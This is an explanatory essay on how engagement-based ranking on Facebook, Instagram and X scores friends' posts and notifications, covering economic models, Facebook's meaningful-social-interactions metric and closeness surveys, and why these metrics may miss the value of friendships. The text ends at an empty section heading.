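# Engagement Ranking and Friendship: What Platform Metrics Miss About Human Welfare

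## How ranking systems decide which friends a person sees

A social media feed is a list of posts that a platform such as Facebook, Instagram or X assembles for a person each time they open the app. Most people follow more accounts than they have time to read. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30 percent of the posts in their feeds, a figure cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. The order of the posts therefore largely determines which friends a person hears from. Software called a ranking system sets this order by scoring candidate posts or notifications for each person and showing the highest-scoring ones first.

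The scores are based mostly on predictions of engagement, meaning actions that a platform can record as they happen. An engagement proxy is one such action (a click, a comment, a minute of viewing) used in place of what the person values. Platforms rely on proxies because, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay explains, they learn immediately whether a user engaged with a post, but nobody has a good way to connect the choice of a single post to that user's satisfaction a year later. Two people can matter a great deal to each other and still hardly ever click on each other's posts, and how much of a friendship's value is missing from the record of clicks is an open question.

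Posts from friends are also no longer the main content of the feed. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls posts from accounts a user has friended or followed "connected content" and all other posts "unconnected content". The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which decided an antitrust suit in Meta's favour, used company data from January 2025. Americans spent 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram viewing content from friends. Much of the rest went to short videos by strangers. The judge also found that people now share mostly through private messages, so the feed carries only part of the contact between friends, and that part is probably shrinking.

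### From a friend's post to a place in the feed

*How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021), by the Facebook managers Lada, Wang and Yan, is the fullest step-by-step account of the process. It follows an invented user called Juan. Since Juan last logged in, his friend Wei has posted a photo of a cocker spaniel, and his friend Saanvi has posted a video from her morning run. A Page he follows has posted an article about the Milky Way, and a cooking group has posted four sourdough recipes.

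The system first gathers candidates, including everything that Juan's friends, Pages and groups have shared with him since his last visit, older posts he never scrolled down to, and posts he has seen that have since started a conversation among his friends. There are usually more than a thousand. A lightweight model then cuts the pool to about 500, so a friend's post can drop out before the more powerful models score it. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, gives the same sequence and figure of 500.

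Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the code that X released in 2025 and found that its main timeline starts from a single pool of about 1,700 posts, from both accounts the user follows and accounts they don't. Before scoring, a fixed rule removes any post older than 48 hours, so someone who opens X twice a week will miss some friends' news as a result. Facebook keeps the two kinds of content apart for longer. It ranks the connected posts first, then inserts suggested posts picked by a separate system, which Meta describes in *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*. A friend's post on Facebook therefore competes with other connected posts for rank, and then with strangers' posts and advertisements for space on the screen.

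Next, models estimate the probability that the viewer will take each of several actions on each candidate. Meta says Facebook's feed uses over 100 prediction models, which estimate such things as whether the viewer will click, comment, share or linger. The inputs, called signals, include a good deal about individual friends. Meta lists how much the viewer has searched for a given connection, what share of the viewer's recent comments went to that connection's posts, and how many times in the past seven days the viewer scrolled quickly past those posts.

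Juan often comments on Saanvi's posts and watches more videos than he looks at photos, so the system predicts that he will like her running video and ranks it above Wei's photo of his dog. Wei's post ranks lower partly because it is a photo, which has nothing to do with Wei himself.

These forecasts are weak for any single post but useful in aggregate. On most platforms, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, a user engages with fewer than 1 in 100 of the posts recommended to them. To put posts in order, a ranking system has to combine the forecasts into a single number for each post.

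### The scoring formula

The usual way to get that number is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

The sum runs over the kinds of action that the system predicts. Facebook's engineers published a formula of this form in 2021, which Social Media Today reproduced, and *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the same one for X. Li and Gao distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts that data can show to be right or wrong, from the weights, which are the platform's judgment of how much each action is worth. In the weights that X made public in 2023, a reply counted 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. The weights it published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0, and no measurement of users' lives required either value for a reply.

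Most systems then adjust the sum. X's 2025 code multiplies the score of a post from an account the viewer does not follow by 0.75, and the score of a reply by another 0.75, though Bekavac and Mayer caution that the live system may override these defaults. A multiplier can also represent how close two people are, as in the "meaningful social interactions" metric that Facebook adopted around 2018. Finally, the system orders the posts and applies some rules for variety, so that Juan does not get several videos in a row.

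An invented example shows how engagement weights can affect a friendship. Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a comment 10 and a share 5, and two posts are competing for the top of one person's feed. One is a close friend's short note about an illness, and the other is a provocative post by an acquaintance.

| | Like (weight 1) | Comment (weight 10) | Share (weight 5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
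| Close friend's note: probability | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | |
| Close friend's note: points | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Acquaintance's post: probability | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.03 | |
| Acquaintance's post: points | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

The acquaintance wins easily. If the system doubles the friend's score for closeness, the note rises to 0.60 and still loses; the multiplier would have to exceed 2.33. (The probabilities here are higher than real ones tend to be, but dividing them all by ten would leave the order unchanged.)

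In this example, no set of positive weights can rank the friend's note above the acquaintance's post, because the post has the higher probability in every column. The problem is what the columns count. If a reader sees the note and telephones the friend, the call adds nothing to any column. The comment column also treats kind and angry comments the same, and more than half of the acquaintance's score comes from comments.

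To get a different result, a platform would have to use something other than these three actions. It could use a stronger multiplier for closeness or add another kind of prediction. Facebook surveys users on whether a post was "worth your time" and trains models to predict the answer. Suppose the viewer would say yes with probability 0.8 for the friend's note and 0.3 for the acquaintance's provocative post. If the new prediction has a weight of 1, the note scores 1.10 and the post 1.00. If the weight is 0.5, the note loses again, so even when a prediction favors the friend, the ranking still depends on the weight the platform chooses.

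Addition also creates what Li and Gao call engagement fungibility, meaning that enough of one reaction can make up for the absence of another at a fixed rate. They are concerned with misinformation, where quick likes and reposts stand in for considered replies. The same property lets a post with many light reactions rank above one that a single reader would have cared about.

### Notifications

Notifications interrupt people, so a system can choose to send nothing, an option that a feed does not have. Someone can still find a friend's post ranked 40th in a feed by scrolling far enough, but they have no way of knowing when the system has withheld a notification.

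Instagram's handling of one type, a daily digest of friends' and other accounts' stories (posts that vanish after 24 hours), shows how the decision works. Meta (2022) used to predict the chance of a click, treat that as a proxy for the notification's quality, and drop the notification if the chance was too low. Its engineers noticed that many of the digests were going to people who would have opened the app and seen the stories anyway. They turned to a difference between two probabilities:

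value of sending = P(active if sent) − P(active if dropped)

To estimate how much a notification changes a user's activity, Instagram dropped half of the eligible notifications at random and trained a model on the results. In an invented example, a heavy user has a 0.95 probability of being active if the digest arrives and 0.93 if it does not, while an occasional user's probabilities are 0.40 and 0.25. The digest raises the probability by 0.02 for the heavy user and 0.15 for the occasional user, so the occasional user gets it. Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications this way and saw no decline in engagement. Measuring the effect of a message seems a real improvement on counting clicks, but the method measures only the effect on Instagram activity, not whether the recipient saw a particular friend's news.

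Clicks can also narrow the range of friends a person hears about. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) acknowledges that if someone often interacts with one friend, the system may keep sending notifications about that friend and pass over others the person also engages with. To counter this, Meta multiplies a notification's score by a penalty when it resembles one sent recently. If a notification about the usual friend scores 0.60 and the penalty for a repeated author halves it to 0.30, a notification about another friend that scores 0.40 ranks higher. It is sent only if it also meets a quality threshold. Meta reports that the framework reduced the daily volume of notifications and raised the rate at which people click on them, but neither result measures the effect on friendships.

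### What there is to measure in a friendship

Sociologists call the closeness of two people the strength of their tie. *The Strength of Weak Ties* (Granovetter, 1973) defines it as a combination of the time two people spend on each other, the emotional intensity of the relationship, its intimacy (mutual confiding), and the services each does for the other. Granovetter thought the combination was probably linear, which would make tie strength a weighted sum much like a feed score, and he left the weights to later research. The inputs to a feed score are different, though, because a platform records some of the time and confiding but very little of services such as a lift to the hospital.

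Later researchers added to the list. Gilbert and Karahalios, in *Predicting Tie Strength With Social Media*, count seven proposed dimensions, among them emotional support and social distance, and observe that in practice studies have often made do with simple stand-ins such as how often or how recently two people were in touch. Frequency is a doubtful stand-in. Granovetter himself counted the vendor who sells a person the morning paper as no tie at all, for all the daily contact. (He did not think that only strong ties matter; the paper is famous for its case for weak ones.)

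Tie strength describes the current state of a relationship. Tie maintenance is the contact and effort that keep it from fading, such as a birthday message, a visit, or a reply to a dull post about a new kitchen. Relational value is the good that a relationship does for both people in it, including support that they rarely call on. A friend who would take someone in at an hour's notice is valuable even in years when nobody needs that help, but those years leave almost no data. Subjective wellbeing refers to people's own reports of happiness, life satisfaction, loneliness, anxiety and low mood, all of which depend on much besides friends.

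Discussions of feeds often conflate what people click on, what they say they want, and what does them good. Economists call what people click on revealed preference, because they take behaviour to show what a person wants. What people say they want is stated preference. The two can differ even for a single post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* warns that a system which rewards lingering over a post will amplify things people cannot help staring at but would never choose to share. Li and Gao cite an audit of X which found that its timeline amplifies divisive content that users say they do not want.

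Asking people is not a reliable way to answer the third question either. The reader in the example might click on the provocative post, say afterwards that the friend's note was the one worth seeing, and then do nothing about it. Ranking the note higher would then please the reader without changing the friendship. A feed score is also calculated for the person viewing the feed, while much of the benefit of a message of sympathy goes to the person who is ill. Platforms can take effects on the author into account. Meta's list of predictions for Facebook includes whether a viewer's interactions with a Page's post will encourage the Page's administrator to share more.

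## Theory: why engagement and the value of a friendship can diverge

Ranking by engagement can serve a friendship poorly for at least four reasons. People click on impulse. Other people learn to post whatever gets clicks. A post's score depends on what one person does, although a friendship benefits two. Ranking may also change whom people accept as friends. Economists and computer scientists have modeled most of these effects, but usually with videos and news in mind, so applying the models to friends requires some extra assumptions.

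### Impulse and considered preference

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it, when the guest may have hoped somebody would take it away. In the paper's model, the platform wants to maximise its users' welfare but can observe only their behaviour, so any harm comes from misreading that behaviour and not from pursuing advertising revenue.

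The model follows one person through a stream of items. Two "systems" in the person's mind control what happens after each item. System 1 is impulsive, and if an item appeals to it, the person moves straight on to the next. Otherwise system 2, which thinks ahead, decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's real ones. Four quantities determine how a visit goes:

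- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it still wants more.
- W is what the person could have gained elsewhere in the time an item takes.
- q, the "span", is the probability after each item that system 2 wants another.
- p, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item triggers system 1.

Until system 2 has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, the person gains v − W per item. System 1 then keeps them scrolling for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs them W. Adding the two parts of the visit gives:

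expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 foresees all this, so the person does not open the app at all if expected welfare is negative. Take an invented user with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8:

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| Anything higher | 0 | 0 |

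Each increase in moreishness makes the visit longer and less worthwhile, until the user quits "cold turkey". An analyst who tracked only visit length would see it rise steadily, and then see the user suddenly leave for no apparent reason.

A longer visit can also be a better one. If p stays at 0 and better content raises the span to 0.875, the person again views 8 items, but their welfare is 8 instead of 2, so counting items cannot distinguish the two visits. Moreishness is not always bad either, since content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. If v rises by 0.8p in the invented case, welfare increases from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and then falls as p rises further.

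This model doesn't include friends, but it can be applied to them. Suppose someone opens an app to catch up with people they know, has seen everything they wanted after five posts, and then watches strangers' videos for a while. The videos make the session longer without adding to its value, which came from the friends' posts, so a team that ranks by session length will add videos. The model's assumption that items are independent of each other suits friendship badly, because a friend's post about a new job means more to someone who saw last month's post about the interview.

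The main reply is that platforms judge themselves by whether people keep coming back, not by the length of a visit. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham writes that platform leaders care most about this long-run retention and would give up a lot of engagement to raise it slightly. He also reports that people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently show higher long-run retention than people with chronological ones. If engagement ranking mostly exploited impulse, we would expect some of those people to have left.

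This is decent evidence that ranked feeds are worth something to users, but retention is a poor measure of how much. In the table, it distinguishes only the last row from the others, because a user whose visits are worth 2 returns just as one whose visits are worth 5 does. Real users differ, so a general fall in welfare would make some of them leave, and a large enough experiment might detect it. People may also keep an account mainly because everyone they know has one.

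### Posting for the metric

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) drops the assumption that the supply of content stays the same when the ranking changes. In its model, two or more creators each make one post. They choose how much effort to put into quality, which users like, and how much into "gaming tricks" such as clickbait or offensiveness, which users dislike. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. The platform shows each user the post with the highest engagement score among those the user is willing to view, and creators want their posts to be shown.

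The simplest version uses two equations:

value to the user = quality − (tricks / t) + α

engagement = quality + tricks

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and α is the value of a post that took no effort. Suppose t and α are both 1 and tricks cost creators nothing. If the platform picks posts at random, creators gain nothing from effort, so they all publish effortless posts and the user gets a value of 1. If the platform ranks by engagement, a creator can add one unit of tricks, which raises engagement to 1 and cuts the user's value to 0. A rival can beat that with 0.3 units of quality and 1.3 of tricks. Engagement rises to 1.6, but the user's value stays at 0 because the extra tricks cancel the benefit of the higher quality.

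Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds in general when all users have the same tolerance. Engagement ranking leaves users strictly worse off than random recommendation whenever α is positive. When α is zero or negative, both methods give users zero benefit.

Engagement ranking can do better when users differ. In a version of the model based on Kleinberg and colleagues' concepts of span and moreishness, it beats random recommendation in some constructed cases where two types of user have fairly similar tolerance, and loses in some where their tolerance is far apart. Presumably, creators who compete for both similar types have to satisfy the less tolerant users, so the more tolerant ones get more than the minimum they would accept. The random feed in all these comparisons is better than it sounds, because it draws only on posts that the user would accept.

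Friends' posts seem to meet the condition on α under which engagement ranking does worse. A blurred photo of a birthday cake takes no effort and is still worth something to the friends of the person who posted it. But the photo is worth nothing to anyone else, which conflicts with the model's assumption that users are identical. The model also assumes that people design posts to beat rivals, which few do with birthday photos. It therefore probably describes the strangers whose posts compete with the photo better than it describes the friend who posted it.

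The evidence for the model is limited. The model implies that posts with more tricks also tend to have higher quality, because users would otherwise skip them. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who had rated how angry the writers of tweets in their feeds seemed. Using anger as a measure of tricks and the number of likes as a measure of quality, they found weak correlations of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. But likes are themselves a form of engagement, so the same correlations would appear if angry tweets simply attracted more likes.

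Platforms also have a commercial reason to penalise tricks. Cunningham agrees that the most engaging content is often bad, such as clickbait and scams, but adds that platforms have increased retention further by combining predictions of engagement with predictions of quality. Immorlica and colleagues similarly show in theory that when users vary enough in their tolerance, ranking by quality alone can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement, because creators respond by making better posts. The researchers describe ranking by quality as an ideal because platforms often cannot observe quality. The quality of a friend's post would be even harder to observe, because it depends on who is reading.

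### Value on both sides

So far the only welfare at stake has been the viewer's. In an invented case, one place in a feed could go to a friend's post or to a stranger's video:

| | Minutes viewed | Worth to viewer | Worth to poster | Total worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's post | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Stranger's video | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ranking by minutes puts the video above the friend's post, even though the post is better for the viewer alone and five times as good for the viewer and poster together.

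A platform could correct this mistake by measuring the viewer's welfare properly. That would not be enough if the post were worth only 0.8 to the viewer, perhaps because the friend had already posted three times about a kitchen renovation. The viewer would be slightly better off with the video, but the total value would still be higher with the post, at 3.8 compared with 1.

The loss is clearer when both friends post. Suppose each of them has one free place in their feed. If both feeds show the friend's post, each person gets 0.8 as a viewer and 3 as a poster, for a total of 3.8. If both feeds show videos, each gets 1. Yet each person does better with a video in their own feed, whatever the other's feed shows. They get 4 instead of 3.8 if the other sees their post, and 1 instead of 0.8 if not. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A platform that showed both people what was best for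 them as viewers would leave them both worse off than if it showed them each other's posts.

This argument assumes that two people's benefits can be added on one scale and that the poster gains from being seen. A friend who is ill may gain little from half a minute of silent reading unless the reader then calls. Being seen can also harm the poster, as when an employer finds photos from a party. Still, the idea that people want an audience has support. *The production and consumption of social media* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models users who value receiving attention as well as reading, and reports that the model's predictions are consistent with data from economists on Twitter.

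One reply is that people care about their friends. A viewer who gave the friend's gain a tenth of its full weight would add 0.3 to the kitchen post's 0.8, and the total of 1.1 would put it ahead of the video. A good measure of the viewer's considered preferences might therefore already include much of the poster's benefit. Platforms also need people to keep posting, so they have a reason to give posters an audience. But this reason applies only to the extent that attention leads to more posts, so it doesn't cover people who will keep posting, or stop, regardless of the attention they get.

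Lee and Sundaram (2026) measure engagement and its value to the reader separately in *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks*. In their simulated networks, everyone reads and posts. A reader's interest in a post depends on how well it matches their tastes, and each further post takes more attention than the last. The attention required by the post in position R is ((R − 1)/(D − 1))², where D is the depth at which a fully rational reader would be expected to stop. Readers act on only a fraction β of this amount. With D = 3, β = 0.3 and an interest of 0.9 in every post, the fourth post takes 2.25, but the reader accounts for only 0.68. Because this is less than 0.9, the reader views the post and ends up 1.35 worse off.

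Lee and Sundaram then compare ways of ordering the feed:

| Feed | Order of posts | What it maximised |
|---|---|---|
| Affinity | Most interesting to the reader first | Total views |
| Consumer | The same, until the next post would be a net loss; then a dull post, so that the reader leaves | Readers' interest minus the cost of their attention |
| Quality | Highest first on a score for such things as accuracy and civility | Average quality of the posts viewed |
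| Auction | Posters bid credits for places in their followers' feeds | Value to posters |

The affinity feed, which represents engagement ranking, got its extra views by leading readers past the point where reading was worthwhile. The consumer feed avoided this, but its advantage disappeared when readers were fully rational (β = 1) and shrank when they were so impulsive that they read nearly everything. On a real email network of 1,005 people, the auction gave posters an average of 36.3 percent more value than the other three feeds.

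The simulation's design nearly guarantees that last result, since only the auction uses what posters say their posts are worth to them. Lee and Sundaram also draw those values independently of readers' interest and assume that posters know them. In real friendships, a post's value to the poster and its interest to readers probably overlap, because people often want to read about the weddings and illnesses that matter most to their friends. The simulation also counts every follower's view equally, but someone with bad news usually wants particular people to see it. The more useful finding is that no feed was best for everyone, so a proposal to rank for welfare has to specify whose welfare it aims to improve.

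### What it means to be friends

In May 2018 a Facebook employee circulated an internal presentation called "Is Ranking Good?", whose answer was "Probably." Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company, later gave it to Congress as part of the Facebook Papers. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe its argument, which is more about the friend list than the feed, in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*.

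The argument starts from the downside of accepting a friend request. Suppose someone reads 50 posts a day and has 100 friends who each post once a day. If the feed shows the newest posts first, any given friend's post has roughly a one in two chance of being read. If the person then accepts 100 acquaintances who post as often, the chance falls to one in four. Acquaintances' posts crowd out friends' posts, so the person has a reason to be selective. In a well-ranked feed, the acquaintances' posts sink to the bottom and crowd out almost nothing. As the employee put it, "The better the ranking algorithm, the lower the cost of 'bad' friendships."

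The employee argued that once adding a friend takes almost no effort, a friend request stops meaning "I care about you" and starts meaning "I might conceivably care about something you share someday." People then accumulate weak connections, through which bad content can spread. They also share less about their own lives, plausibly because a post about a divorce would now reach many of their coworkers. This harm differs in kind from that of a badly chosen post at the top of the feed, and better predictions would make it worse.

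The same employee called the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal" and reported that usage and engagement drop immediately wherever Facebook turns ranking off. People appear to prefer ranked feeds to chronological ones. Colleagues who commented on the presentation disagreed with its criticisms.

An immediate drop in usage is not conclusive evidence that people want ranking, though. In the table of moreishness above, going from p = 0.75 to p = 0 cuts viewing from 8 items to 5 but raises welfare from 2 to 5. The long-run retention Cunningham reports is better evidence, but it doesn't refute the employee's point, since people can prefer a ranked feed while their friend lists become less meaningful.

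*Curation Algorithms and Filter Bubbles in Social Networks* presents a formal model that supports the first half of the argument but casts doubt on the second. In the model, an algorithm that matches content to users' tastes makes them less selective about whom they follow and increases the number of connections. Content creators get lower payoffs because they compete harder, but readers can be better off overall. Weak ties also have benefits, as Granovetter argued, and a feed that lets someone stay in touch with 300 former classmates with little effort may benefit them.

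A friend link also probably never meant only affection. In the model of Filippas and colleagues, users barter attention by agreeing to be each other's audience, even without any ranking. Ranking might undermine the barter, because following someone back no longer guarantees that either person will see the other's posts.

### What data could refute

Researchers could test the impulse model by randomly giving some people a feed that creates a stronger urge to keep scrolling and asking them later, away from the app, whether the time was well spent. If the model is right, viewing time should rise and ratings should fall for at least some kinds of content, and some heavy users should quit abruptly. If ratings rose with viewing time for every kind of content, viewing time would be a reasonable proxy for welfare. The extension to friends also predicts that friends' posts get high ratings for the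 time they take and seldom keep people scrolling.

The effects of gaming should build up slowly, as creators learn what works. They should also be hard to detect in an ordinary platform test, which changes the feed for a small share of viewers and so gives creators little reason to change their behavior. A fair test would switch a whole community to engagement ranking and give creators time to adapt. If tricks did not increase, or if users with similar tolerance for tricks ended up better off than under random recommendation, the model of Immorlica and colleagues would be wrong about that community.

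Oddly, their model also predicts that among users with the same tolerance, the average quality of what they view rises as tricks become easier, because creators who put less effort into tricks can put more into quality. Publishing a ranking formula makes it easier to game, so quality should improve. X published its weights in 2023, and a decline in quality afterwards would be weak evidence against the model, because much else at the company was changing.

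Testing the two-sided argument requires surveying posters. If a test shows people more friend content but surveys only viewers, it cannot detect a benefit to the friends who posted it. If people whose posts reached more of their friends felt no closer to them and no better supported, then the 3 in the invented example should be near 0, and measuring the viewer's welfare well would be enough. Asking posters and viewers to rate the same posts would also help check Lee and Sundaram's simulation. The closer the two sets of ratings are, the less an auction could add.

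"Is Ranking Good?" implies that people whose feeds are no longer ranked will turn down more friend requests and remove more existing friends. It also implies that they will share more about their personal lives, but only if their friends' feeds are unranked too, since those feeds determine who sees a post. If friend lists and posts stayed the same, the argument would fail. If people became more selective, that would fit *Curation Algorithms and Filter Bubbles in Social Networks* equally well. To learn whether people had lost anything by being less selective before, researchers would have to ask them about the friendships themselves.

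## Company documents: how platforms score friendships

Facebook has tried at least three times to estimate how close its users are. In 2018 it began weighting comments and likes by the relationship between the people involved. In 2019 it asked users to name their closest friends. For Friend Bubbles, a feature it launched in October 2025, it trained one model on what people say about their friends and another on how they react to videos those friends have liked.

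The evidence about how platforms score friendships comes from company announcements, engineering articles and the internal Facebook notes that Frances Haugen gave to Congress. Announcements rarely include numbers. The notes do, but they reached the public through one former employee and the journalists who chose which ones to describe, so they may not be typical of what the company knew.

### Meaningful social interactions

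In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri, then head of News Feed, announced the first attempt in January 2018. Facebook would predict which posts a person might want to discuss with friends, such as requests for advice or travel tips, and move them up the feed. It would also favour posts from friends and family over public content.

Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, compared the public case for the change with internal memos. In public, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their wellbeing, and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. In the memos, employees worried that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017. People had also been writing fewer original posts for years, and staff feared that they would eventually leave. The two motives do not have to conflict,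 because, as one employee said in a training video, people will probably leave an app that is bad for them.

The designers of the new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz reconstructed their method from internal notes. The designers surveyed over 69,000 people in five of Facebook's largest countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction. Many put little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

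The designers also looked at experiments in which some posts got a few more likes and others a few more comments. They used the results to predict how many extra posts people would write after each kind of feedback.

Unlike a viewer's clicks, both methods took account of the person who posts. But the survey measured what feedback meant to people, while the experiments measured how much more they posted. Someone who posts once a year and treasures the replies would count in the survey but hardly at all in the experiments.

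Metz gives these values for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words. A message or reshare qualified if it had a photo or video. (Hagey and Horwitz give 30 points for an RSVP and 5 for a reply to an invitation, so the notes may describe different versions.) Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on the relationship, such as 0.5 for members of the same group or 0.3 for strangers. Neither account gives the number for friends.

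Suppose the multiplier for friends was 1, and someone posts about an illness in the family. A friend who comments "Thinking of you both this week" adds 30 points, and a friend who taps a heart adds 5. A stranger's six-word insult adds 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, nearly twice as much as the heart. A friend who writes "So sorry, love you" doesn't add 30 points because the comment is only four words long.

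These weights vary more by type of interaction than by relationship, even though the survey had found that the person matters more. A significant comment is worth 30 times as much as a like, while a friend with a multiplier of 1 is worth a little over three times as much as a stranger. Close friends may have had a multiplier of 9, which would give relationships the same 30-fold range. The range of the weights is also only a rough guide to their influence, because some interactions are far more common than others.

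Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the survey work looked quite limited, because the note mentions no questions about the content of posts or comments. The point system also ignored what people wrote, as the insult in the example shows.

By the company's own measures, MSI worked for a time. According to an internal note from November 2019, MSI increased likes and comments between users, the number of people using Facebook daily, revenue, and time spent looking at News Feed. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell. Both may be right, since the note's figure covers News Feed and theirs covers the whole platform.

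There is much less evidence on bonds between users. According to one memo, users found content from close connections more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt the quality of their feeds had declined. Both findings are about posts, and neither account mentions a test of whether people had grown closer to their friends.

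Publishers and political parties caused part of the trouble by responding to the change much as the gaming model of Immorlica and colleagues would predict. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80 percent. Friends presumably did not redesign their posts this way, but their posts had to compete for space with posts from people who did.

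### Changing the weights

Facebook soon began relying less on MSI in some places. In April 2018 it found that the metric was reducing daily use among Android users in India, and by the end of September it was combining MSI with more video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team decided that MSI was no longer an effective way to increase sessions and that ranking public content was a better one. The team was judging MSI by how often people opened the app, although Zuckerberg had justified it by its benefits to their relationships.

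MSI also became a metric that other changes were not supposed to reduce. In 2020 a team proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. The boost helped false and divisive content spread. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI.

The "angry" reaction shows how much judgment went into the numbers. It started at 5 points, like the other reactions, and Facebook later cut it to 1.5. In July 2020 staff asked the communications department whether 0.5 or 0 would be easier to defend in public, and they chose 0. Company data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and Nieman Lab (2021) reports that activity on Facebook was unaffected. Around the same time, Facebook planned to stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments.

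For public posts, this looks like an improvement with no downside. Between friends the benefit is less clear, because an angry face under a post about a stolen bicycle expresses sympathy. Meta now goes further and uses predictions of an angry reaction to lower a post's rank. An emoji's meaning can also vary by place. One employee wrote that people in Myanmar take a "haha" on a serious post as an insult.

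Meta's ranking system still uses a version of the idea. Meta says that one of the predictions it uses most often is how likely a person is to "meaningfully interact" with a post, which it defines as some combination of commenting, liking, reacting, sharing and spending time viewing. Viewing time can now count as part of a meaningful interaction, although Mosseri told CNN in 2018 that Facebook was slightly overvaluing time and undervaluing interactions.

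### Asking people who their friends are

Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin (2019) explain in *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* that before May 2019, Facebook guessed whom users wanted to hear from using factors such as how often two people interacted, how many friends they shared, and whether one had marked the other as a close friend. That month, it also asked some users directly to list their closest friends.

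The company then looked for patterns that set these friends apart, such as appearing in the same photos, checking in at the same places, and continually reacting to and commenting on the same posts. Facebook used the patterns to estimate how close everyone else was to their friends, and moved posts higher in the feed if they came from the friends it judged closest.

Photos and check-ins are more informative than likes because they record time people spent together, which is part of Granovetter's definition of tie strength. But they favour friends who live nearby, go out and post about it on Facebook. Two old friends who live on different continents and talk on the phone every Sunday leave no shared photos or check-ins.

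In the survey, Facebook asked people whom they were closest to, but it used the answers to predict whom they most wanted to hear from. These will usually be the same people, but someone might talk to her husband all day and have no need of his posts, yet be eager for news of a cousin she hasn't seen in ten years.

Sethuraman and colleagues note that the people someone wants to hear from may change within a year, or even a few months, and say that Facebook continuously updates its models from users' interactions. This makes sense for a friendship that has ended. But a friendship can also go quiet because one person is caring for a new baby, and a model that learns from interactions may then rank the friend's posts lower just when the two have the fewest other ways to keep in touch.

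The change affected the order of friends' posts and was not meant to increase their number. Sethuraman and colleagues state that users would not necessarily see more content from friends. A close friend's post would rank higher, but most likely by displacing a less close friend's, so the survey did not help determine how much of the feed should go to friends.

### What the current feeds record

Meta's public lists of signals and predictions are more up to date than the leaked notes, but they omit the weights and cover only some of the models. Meta's list for the Facebook feed has two entries under "Data about Friends": how many friends a person has, and how often the person interacts with content from each one. Elsewhere, Meta lists a prediction that is specific to one friend but still forecasts engagement. It estimates whether someone has a "deep/strong intent to engage" with a connection's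 posts, and it draws on the searches and comments described earlier and the person's total likes and other actions involving that connection.

Meta sorts its Facebook predictions into three groups by how well they indicate that a post is valuable, and tends to use the first group most. The first group includes predictions of how likely someone is to be interested in content from their friends, whether they will click or share, and how long they will spend viewing. The second includes a prediction, based on survey answers, of whether they will find a post "worth your time".

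Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, which the company updated in June 2026, lists ten predictions, almost all about attention. They include whether a person will skip a post, turn the sound on, look at the author's profile or send the post to someone in a private message. Another is whether the first post will keep the person in the feed for the rest of the session. None estimates how close two people are. One prediction is how likely a person is to enjoy a post, but the system infers this from likes, comments, reshares and viewing time, the same behaviour it uses for the other predictions.

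Instagram's list covers only "some of the significant predictions", so the company may have a closeness model that isn't listed. Nothing on either platform's list corresponds to a telephone call, a visit or a favour.

Users can correct the system themselves by marking accounts as favourites, whose posts both apps then prioritise. This lets users state a preference very directly, and it could help with the cousin in the earlier example. However, people have to find the setting and keep it current. It is also as one-sided as the survey, because marking the cousin as a favourite doesn't make her more likely to see one's own posts.

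### Friend Bubbles

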